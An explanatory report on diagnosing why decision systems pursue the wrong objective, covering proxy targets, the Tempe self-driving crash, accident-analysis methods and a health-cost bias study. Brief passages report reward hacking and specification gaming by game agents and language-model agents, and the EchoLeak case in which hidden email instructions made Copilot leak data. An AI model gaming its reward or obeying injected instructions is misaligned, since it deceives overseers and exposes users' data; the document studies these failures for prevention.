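# Root-cause analysis of learned versus intended objectives in deployed decision systems

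## What does it mean for a system to learn the wrong objective?

A decision system is software whose scores, rankings or actions determine or influence decisions. Hospitals use such systems to select patients for extra care, welfare offices to flag claims for checking, police forces to plan patrols, and social media companies to order the posts a user sees. A system's intended objective is the outcome that the people responsible for it wanted it to serve. Some systems follow rules written by a programmer, but many are trained, which means that a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the software does well on a measure its developers chose. That measure is rarely identical to the intended objective, and software can also do well on it for reasons that no longer hold after training. A system may therefore work just as its training shaped it and still do harm. Root-cause analysis, a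 practice used in engineering and accident investigation, here means working back from the harm to the point where the learned behaviour diverged from the intended objective.

### Two ways of training

Most scoring systems learn from past cases. For each case, the developers have some facts, written X (such as a patient's age and earlier diagnoses), and a recorded result, written Y and called the target or label (such as whether the patient was back in hospital within a month). Training searches for a function f that keeps the average gap between f(X) and Y small across the recorded cases. The developers then test f on cases they held back from training, and if it does well, they apply it to new people whose Y nobody knows yet.

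Other systems learn from rewards, which is called reinforcement learning. The software, or agent, takes actions such as moving a game character or writing a reply, then receives a score called the reward signal. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score can come from a formula, a game's points counter, or a second model trained on people's ratings.

Developers convey their intended objective to a system only through the training cases and the score that grades its performance on them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes training as selecting from a large family of functions according to their scores on the training data. Two functions can score equally well on that data but behave differently on new cases. Which one training selects depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting values.

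### From intention to use

Many steps separate an intended objective from its effect. Suppose a city council owns 1,000 flats, and damp in some of them makes tenants ill. The council's intended objective is for fewer people to fall ill, and an official has to turn it into a written requirement for a contractor: "rank the flats so that inspectors reach serious damp first." This requirement ignores who lives in each flat. A moderately damp flat with an asthmatic baby in it may matter more for health than a damper one where a healthy adult lives. The requirement "cut the number of open damp complaints" would leave out even more of the objective, since staff could meet it by closing complaints faster.

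Nobody has measured the damp in every flat, but the council keeps a file of tenants' complaints, so the contractor trains a model to predict whether a flat's tenant will complain about damp in the coming year. This target is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest, which here is damp. Tenants who speak little English or fear eviction complain less than their neighbours, regardless of how damp their flats are.

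The trained model itself may also be poor. The file may be too small for it to pick up any pattern, or the complaints may have come mostly from one estate with old boilers, so that the model scores flats by their boilers. A decision rule then turns the scores into actions, here by sending inspectors to the fifty highest-scoring flats each month. The rule can go wrong even if the scores measure damp perfectly. If the wettest blocks are due for demolition in the spring, inspectors can do little there and would do more good in flats where a new extractor fan would cure the damp.

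The last stage is how people use the system. Inspectors skip flats where nobody answers the door. A clerk routinely rejects complaints from flats with low scores, although no one designed or tested the scores for that use.

According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at the AI company DeepMind divide the same path more coarsely, into an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). The finer division is more useful to a reviewer because faults at different stages need different repairs. Better data, for example, will not fix a badly written requirement.

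### Three errors that look alike

From the outside, several of these failures produce the same complaint: the inspectors went to the wrong flats. To separate them, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the thing that decision-makers care about but cannot observe directly, and Y for the recorded proxy. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* uses the plainer terms "ideal target" and "actual target" for the same pair. In the council's case Y* is serious damp and Y is a complaint. The model's total error then splits in two:

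Y* − f(X) = (Y* − Y) + (Y − f(X))

When a model predicts Y poorly, the gap Y − f(X) is large. Ordinary testing on held-out cases measures this gap, and more data or a better model can shrink it. Improving the model does not change the gap Y* − Y.

Suppose the council has two estates of 500 flats, North and South, each with 50 seriously damp flats. In North, 40 of the 50 affected households complain; in South, 10 do, and no other households complain on either estate. A model that predicts complaints perfectly will list 50 flats, 40 of them in North. It will miss half of the seriously damp flats, and 40 of the 50 it misses will be in South. This example is a version of the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues credit to earlier work on child-welfare screening. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain.

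Y and Y* can part for reasons other than poor measurement, and Guerdan and colleagues list four more, all of which arise when past decisions affected the outcomes on file:

- Intervention effects: the council repaired some flats years ago, so their tenants stopped complaining, and the record makes those flats look safe without repairs.
- Selective labels: earlier decisions allowed the outcome to be seen only in some cases, as when the council knows about hidden mould only where inspectors went in.
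- Selection bias: inspectors favoured certain kinds of flat when they chose where to go.
- Confounding: something that nobody wrote down, such as a caretaker's tip, influenced both the choice of flat and what happened there.

Guerdan and colleagues cite work in which models that ignored the effects of interventions underestimated the risk to the high-risk people who would have benefited most from help.

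Since Y* is missing from the data, testing on held-out cases cannot confirm that Y is a good substitute for it. That judgement depends on assumptions about how one gives rise to the other, which developers often make without noticing. Brookings recommends checking a system first against the recorded target and then against the ideal one, using whatever data on the real outcome can be found. Its example is a health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their need for care.

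A model can pass both checks and still lead to a bad decision, as it did with the blocks awaiting demolition. There f(X) was close to Y*, so the model was good at identifying the dampest flats, but the decision should have depended on where a visit would help most. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises developers to decide what information would be most useful to the decision-maker before working with any data. That advice applies to this problem as much as to a wrongly chosen target.

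### Misspecification and misgeneralisation

Systems that learn by reward show most clearly that a wrong objective can have two different causes. One is misspecification, in which the target or reward does not match the intended objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an early and often repeated example. Most people would say that the aim of the video game CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

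The agent did very well by the measure it was trained on. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) therefore attributes such cases to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make matters worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a common error in which people build their beliefs about how to reach the goal into the reward, so that it rewards means as well as ends. In the paper's simple model, even a slight mixture of the two leads to poor results by the true measure. The boat race looks like an example, because the targets lie on the way to the finish on a normal run.

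Misgeneralisation occurs when the target or reward is acceptable but the trained model pursues something else in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which matched what the researchers wanted. But in every training level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

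Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from misgeneralisation by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the reward, which is high for misspecification and low for misgeneralisation. Computing the reward for the episodes that went wrong therefore gives a reviewer a good first clue, though many deployed systems don't record the reward and the reviewer has to reconstruct it.

The two failures also need different remedies. More training on the same points would only have made the boat better at circling. CoinRun's reward could stay as it was, and placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a formal explanation. In some levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one, so training on them gives no signal against the proxy.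 CoinRun's original training set contained only such levels.

The boundary is less clear than the two games suggest. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment, so by their definition a coin that always stands at the right is a misspecification. Here the term covers only the target or reward, to separate two faults that need different repairs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that investigators trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, rather than automatically blaming the objective.

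A system can fail because it executes badly rather than because it learned the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent avoided the obstacles and followed the bot, losing points as it went. Shah and colleagues count only the second result as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its navigation skill only in that case.

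In scoring systems, the failure most similar to CoinRun's is reliance on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the target in the training data but has no bearing on the thing of interest. The old boilers were a shortcut. Shortcuts cause problems after a distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. For example, the ranking will stop working when the council replaces the boilers.

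Misspecified rewards remain a problem for current models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote a set of classic test games as text tasks for language models, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Before any training on the tasks, the models got high visible rewards but fell short on the hidden measure. Training them on the visible reward widened the gap. Terms vary, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for models that learn to exploit a flawed reward during training, and "specification gaming" for models that exploit a flawed task while in use.

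### In what sense a system "has" an objective

A trained system's learned objective is the goal that best explains what it does across situations. Saying that the CoinRun agent had a learned objective of reaching the end of the level is more careful than saying it wanted to. Reviewers cannot observe a learned objective directly, so they infer it from evidence. Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well in a given setting. By this definition, the model does not need to represent the goal internally or desire it, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

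Langosco and colleagues found that "move right" and "move to the wall" both explained their agent's behaviour, so they built levels whose end wall the character could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the part of the system that estimates how promising a position is gave its highest values to standing at the wall, so two components of the same agent fitted different goals. The coin also had some effect on the agent's behaviour, since the agent missed it less often than a policy blind to coins would have. "Move right" is therefore a good but incomplete summary of what the agent did. Inferring goals from behaviour is harder still with language-model agents.

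A wrongly coded fixed rule differs from a wrongly learned objective because no training process chose it from several candidates. Suppose the contractor had not trained a model but had written a rule to list every flat whose humidity sensor reads above 70 percent, and had typed "below" by mistake. A reviewer could find and correct that line without having to infer what the system had learned. The rest of the chain still applies, since humidity may be a bad proxy for mould and inspectors may misuse a correct list.

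### Causes and contributing factors

Data can mislead through gaps and feedback loops. A data gap is any case, outcome, group or category that the training data do not record, such as the damp flats in South whose tenants never complained. A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data later used to train or evaluate it. If inspectors visit high-scoring flats and log the damp they find, and the contractor retrains the model on those logs, next year's scores will favour the places inspectors have already visited.

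"Root cause" has no single accepted meaning. The Mission Assurance Improvement Workshop's *Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide*, written for engineers, defines it as the ultimate cause or causes whose removal would have prevented the problem from recurring. Fermilab's *Causal Analysis* (2022), part of the American physics laboratory's quality manual, adds contributing causes, which are conditions that did not start the problem but without which it could not have happened or would have been less severe. NASA (2018) defines causes in general more strictly, requiring each to be necessary and sufficient on its own to bring about the mishap.

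Few failures of decision systems would meet NASA's test. The complaint target did harm in South only because tenants there complained less and the council relied on the ranking. The engineers' definition suits such cases better, and it allows for more than one root cause. A different target would have prevented the harm, and a survey of a few dozen flats on each estate might have done so too. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a workshop report on what computer security can learn from aviation, goes further and prefers to speak only of contributing factors, because complex systems rarely fail for a single reason. For AI incidents, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says an analysis has to identify technical, organisational and contextual factors, among other things, and describes the practice as still nascent in AI safety.

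## How does a failure review get from a harm to its causes?

Root-cause analysis is still new to AI, so reviewers borrow most of their method from industries that have long investigated accidents, such as aviation and chemicals. They usually produce a post-mortem, a written review of what happened, why, and what will change. They follow much the same steps whether the system ranks damp flats or drives a car, and they often return to an earlier step when they learn something new.

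### The steps of a review

Reviewers start by deciding which events to investigate and putting them in order. With software, even when the failure began can be unclear. The council's failure might have begun when the first tenant fell ill in a flat that inspectors had passed over, or when the contractor chose complaints as the target. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unsolved the question of when a single AI incident begins and ends.

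Harm can also go on for some time before anyone reports it. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in products that combine several AI components. When a system kept running but its output was wrong, people took 4.2 days on average to notice, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The true gap may be wider, because the sample included only incidents with a documented root cause and so left out failures nobody managed to explain.

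Next, someone has to save the exact version of the model, its settings, its training data, and the inputs and outputs from the time of the harm, because companies routinely replace models and delete logs. Without the original version, nobody can reliably reproduce the failure or test an explanation of it. Organisational records matter too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* mentions changes made after launch, documented safeguards and risk assumptions, and how people approved decisions or raised concerns.

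Reviewers then establish what the system was for, using documents written before the harm, such as contracts, requirements and training manuals, because people remember what they wanted less reliably once they know how things turned out. If the council's contract required fewer open complaints, the contractor may have delivered that, and the divergence from the intended objective happened before anyone trained a model.

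Next, the reviewers list rival explanations and work out what else would be true if each were correct. Suppose a tenant fell ill in a damp flat that no inspector visited. If the model was badly trained, it will also predict complaints poorly on held-out cases. If complaints were a bad proxy for damp, the model may predict complaints well and still disagree with a survey of damp. If the inspector skipped the flat, it will be on that month's list of fifty flats to inspect.

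The best way to decide between explanations is usually a counterfactual test, in which reviewers change one suspected cause, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. The contractor could retrain the model on surveyed damp instead of complaints, using the same flats and the same facts about them, and check whether the sick tenant's flat moves up the ranking. Software suits this kind of test because reviewers can rerun it. They can't rerun a council's staffing decisions, so their conclusions about those have to be more tentative.

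Finally, the reviewers separate causes from contributing factors and assign each repair to a person who can carry it out, with a date and a way to check that it worked.

### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to prevent more of them, and does not assign blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is an unusually detailed review of an automated system's decisions. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo controlled by experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the software and was testing it on public roads, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

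The car's own data allowed investigators to reconstruct the last seconds. In the table, "other" means an object of unknown type.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the pedestrian; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The software discards her earlier positions |
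| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No conflict with the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Each change erases her history again |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Another change, another new object |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No conflict with the car's path |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
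| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second pause in braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The pause ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. It relied instead on the goal that the designers had assigned to each type of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

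Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either. The software could predict that such a person would cross only from their movements, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, operators told investigators they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

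The braking rules made things worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision, not just to soften the impact.

The software reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. Most of what went wrong followed from rules that people had written, so the Tempe crash mainly reflects bad design assumptions. The unstable classification comes closest to a failure of learning, but the NTSB says only briefly that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. Reviewers focused on learned behaviour would also ask whether the training data included people walking bicycles across a road at night.

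### How the investigators tested rival explanations

Investigators at the scene found that the streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough, and that the road looked much brighter than it did in the car's video. Darkness had been an obvious possible cause because she becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, police and investigators returned to the road at the same hour. An officer driving the same car saw a colleague in similar dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so 637 feet is a generous estimate of how far away a driver could have seen the pedestrian.

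Investigators ruled out other explanations on evidence of varying strength. They inspected the car and found no mechanical defect that could have contributed. Although nobody had tested the operator's blood, they also ruled out fatigue and drugs, based on a police expert's examination at the scene, interviews and phone records.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job. The tablet's log recorded no such activity, and streaming service records showed her account playing a television show for the entire trip. Cabin video showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

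The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. To test whether this braking would have made a difference, Volvo simulated the crash with it switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research also staged the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it.

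Uber ran the third test, a simulation with its software from September 2018. This version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for jaywalking, and brake without first pausing. The result suggests that these changes together would have prevented the crash, but it is weaker evidence about causes because it does not isolate the effect of any one change. Volvo and Uber also both had an interest in the results of their simulations.

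### From the operator to the company

The operator had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the automation gets better, which researchers call automation complacency. Uber had weakened the safeguards against it. About five months before the crash, it cut the operators per car from two to one, on the grounds that the new tablet made note-taking simpler. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash.

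The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it.

The Board's formal finding states that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the software because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone." It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. It adds that the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department oversaw testing too loosely. The report analyses the software's design at length, but the finding does not name it and addresses it only through Uber's failure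 to assess the risks of testing the software.

### Five whys, fault trees and failure mode analysis

Five whys, a technique from Toyota's factories, is one of several standard ways engineers organise causes like these. The reviewer asks why the harm happened, then why that cause arose, and so on for about five rounds. In Tempe, the car hit the pedestrian because the operator did not brake. She did not brake because she was watching her phone, and she could do that trip after trip because supervisors seldom checked the video. They seldom checked because the company had no proper system for managing safety.

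The technique is quick and leads reviewers to look beyond the nearest person to blame. But it follows a single path, and the first answer largely determines where it ends. An equally true chain of answers starts with the software's failure to brake and leads to the engineers' worry about false alarms. The technique also tends to stall when it reaches a trained model. "The model gave that flat a low score" is a correct answer, but reviewers can't explain the score without running experiments.

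A fault tree can show many paths to a harm. The reviewer puts the harm at the top and works downwards, joining events with AND where all of them had to happen and with OR where any one was enough. For the Tempe crash, AND joins three events: the software did not brake in time, the operator did not brake in time, and the Volvo's own system did not brake. Engineers can assign a probability to each event and multiply the probabilities under an AND if those events are independent.

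Invented numbers illustrate the danger in that assumption. Suppose the software misses one hazard in 10,000 and a watchful operator misses one in 100. Together they should miss one in a million. If the operator looks down 34 percent of the time and misses everything that happens then, the figure becomes about one in 29,000. The two kinds of miss also aren't independent, since a more reliable car encourages its operator to look away. The Volvo's automatic braking adds no protection, because Uber had switched it off.

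The events at the bottom of a fault tree are usually breakages, such as a dead sensor. A reviewer could add "the design has no goal for jaywalkers", but only after finding it by other means. Mylius (2024) explored building fault trees with language models. That could save work drafting the branches, but someone would still have to check each one against logs and tests, since a plausible cause may have played no part in the case.

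Failure mode and effects analysis works upwards from a product's parts, usually before the product goes into use. Engineers list each component, the ways it could fail, and the effect of each failure. They often rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. After an accident, reviewers can check whether the failure was on the list and, if so, why nobody acted on it.

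This method's weakness is that it examines one component at a time. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and discarded the pedestrian's history, and each fault would have done less damage without the other. Paul and Nandy describe a similar interaction at a company whose software searched documents and wrote answers from them. A routine job changed the model that encoded the documents but left the old one encoding users' questions, so the two no longer matched. The search still returned documents and the answers still read well, so for nine days nobody noticed that the answers came from irrelevant material.

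### Leveson's alternative

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most of the older tools assume accidents come from things failing. Software rarely fails in that sense. It contributes to accidents when it does what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe where people use it. Trained models add a further problem, because training selects their behaviour and the developers may not have intended it.

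Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposes an accident model called STAMP, which treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person, a program or a manager. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the current state of what it controls, and updates that picture from feedback. If the picture is wrong, an accident can happen even though every part works.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, a protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare that burns off waste gas. The system worked as designed, but closing the outlet also trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm it. Tests had once confirmed this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody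 had repeated the tests. A company makes much the same mistake when it relies on a test of its model from years ago on a different population.

CAST is the method for analysing accidents with this model. It has five steps, and the software company Red Hat recommends it for service outages as well:

1. Assemble the basic information about the loss.
2. Draw the control structure, from the physical process up to managers and regulators.
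3. Examine each controller's part in the loss, including what it had to go on at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback.
5. Draw up a programme of improvements.

A CAST analysis of the Tempe crash would put the driving software, the operator, her supervisors and the state of Arizona in one diagram. The software's process model represented a walking woman as a stationary object. The operator had learned to trust the car after dozens of uneventful trips. Her supervisors had video feedback but rarely looked at it, and Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. Because nothing broke, this diagram explains the crash better than a list of faulty parts would.

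Reviewers can use CAST to identify a false belief in a person or a false assumption in a program, but it has no special method for finding which cues a trained model uses, so they still need experiments for that. CAST also depends on asking people about their decisions while they still remember them. Leveson could only guess at some of the management decisions behind Moerdijk because the original report did not explain them.

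There is little evidence that this accident-review method outperforms older ones. Leveson highlights a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where an experienced team using the established HAZOP method recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The comparison covered only one plant and tested STPA, a sister method for finding hazards in advance, rather than the accident-review method.

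### Incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser or an email account. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to such systems. They sort possible causes into three groups and match each group to the records that an investigator would need:

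- System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning method, the standing instructions known as the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code connecting the model to its tools. Investigators need the system prompt, logs from the scaffolding, and documentation of what changed between versions.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page containing hostile instructions. The relevant records are the user's prompts, the outside material that the agent read, and the state and errors of each tool.
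- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed its inputs, understood them, chose a course of action or carried it out. The agent's written reasoning and its actions are the main evidence.

Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" to classify behaviour, and say explicitly that it doesn't imply a human-like mind. The groups also form a chain, since errors of understanding or choice arise from how developers built the agent and the situation it was in. Some causes fit two groups. For example, a badly specified reward is part of the system but also expresses the task.

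Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The two errors need different repairs, and telling them apart would require the full activity logs, the model's reasoning, and the history of its defences.

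Such records may be gone before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. The paper recommends longer storage where agents handle riskier work, such as financial decisions, while acknowledging the harm to privacy. Even complete logs may be misleading, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Investigators can partly compensate by rerunning the agent from the same point, if they have the same version and settings. The framework is still a proposal, and EchoLeak mainly shows how little an investigator can establish without the records.

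### Is there a single root cause?

Many safety researchers object to the idea of a root cause. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn of "root cause seduction". Believing in a single root cause gives people an illusion of control, and they usually settle on an operator's error or a technical fault. They fix that but not the process that produced it, so the same accident happens again.

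The Tempe crash would probably not have happened, or would have been much less severe, if the operator had watched the road, the Volvo's automatic braking had been on, or the software had tracked the pedestrian properly. It would not have happened if the pedestrian had used the crosswalk. Each of these four factors was necessary in roughly the same sense, so the facts alone do not make one of them the root cause.

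Hindsight then makes the choice look easier than it was. Before the crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its software in control. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and none involved hitting a pedestrian. An engineer who studied only that list would have worried about rear-end collisions. Uber still bears some responsibility, though, because it was already training its operators to expect jaywalkers. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the events were predictable except for the exact time and place.

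Defenders of root-cause analysis can reply that engineers can distinguish between the candidates by asking whether removing a cause would stop the problem from recurring. Dismissing the operator would have done little to make the next trip safer, since at least 18 of her colleagues had broken the same rule. Changing the software to account for jaywalkers would help with jaywalkers, but not with the next thing its designers overlooked. Real oversight of operators would guard against both rule-breaking and gaps in the software. Leveson similarly argues that events close to an accident are usually unique to it, while weaknesses in management and design processes contribute to many different losses.

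The NTSB's recommendations fit this reply better than its statement of probable cause does. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but addressed all six recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities, and one to Uber.

But the result of the recurrence test depends on how broadly a reviewer describes the problem, because it takes less to prevent another crash with a jaywalker than to prevent any crash the designers failed to foresee.

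The result is also a prediction, and some predictions are much easier to check than others. Engineers could replay the crash with different software, but not with a better-run company. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put two operators back in each car, added live monitoring of their attention, reorganised its safety staff and rewritten parts of the software. It also limited the tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Even with a perfect record under those conditions, Uber could not have established which changes mattered.

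## How do reviewers show that a system predicted the wrong target?

Reviewers can test whether a system predicted the wrong target by retraining the same model on a different target and comparing the results. They need the system's scores, the data behind them, and a separate measure of what its users wanted to know. Outsiders rarely get all three. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had them for a system that chose American patients for extra medical care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019).

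### The health-cost study

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This care is expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Ideally, the software would estimate how much each patient would gain from the programme. That is hard, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, and developers build models to predict future needs.

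The researchers studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015. For each patient and year, the researchers had the risk score, the diagnoses and laboratory results from the health record, and the cost of care from insurance claims.

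The model's inputs came from the previous year's claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its target was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year.

Obermeyer and colleagues first compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Judging by earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30 percent difference in death rates.

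In the same comparison for costs, the difference almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model therefore predicted its recorded target about equally well for both groups.

Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions. A smaller share of spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts these costs accurately has to underestimate Black patients' needs.

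A reviewer who looked only at average spending would have missed this, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 versus $7,540).

The study does not establish why equally ill patients cost different amounts. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot be the reason. The paper suggests poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination and distrust of doctors as possible reasons. It also cites a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. A hospital can replace the target without knowing why costs differ, but the lower spending on Black patients would continue.

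To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated a ranking without the gap in health. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

### Changing only the target

The comparison of health and cost is strong evidence against the target, but the model could have had other faults too. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained three new models that differed only in their target, using two-thirds of the hospital's data, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total costs, another predicted "avoidable" costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the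 patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, and the other two did nearly as well, so a developer could have defended any of them by ordinary measures of performance. But the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the chronic-conditions model as with the total-cost model. The models differed only in their target, so the choice of target caused that change.

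The increase to 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a repair could achieve than the simulation's 46.5 percent, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a working model would have to predict. Neither figure measures an improvement in health, since the study did not test whether the newly selected patients would do better in the programme.

The hospital's doctors had a say in who joined, so they could have corrected the ranking, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health, regardless of the original score, would have raised the figure to 29.2 percent.

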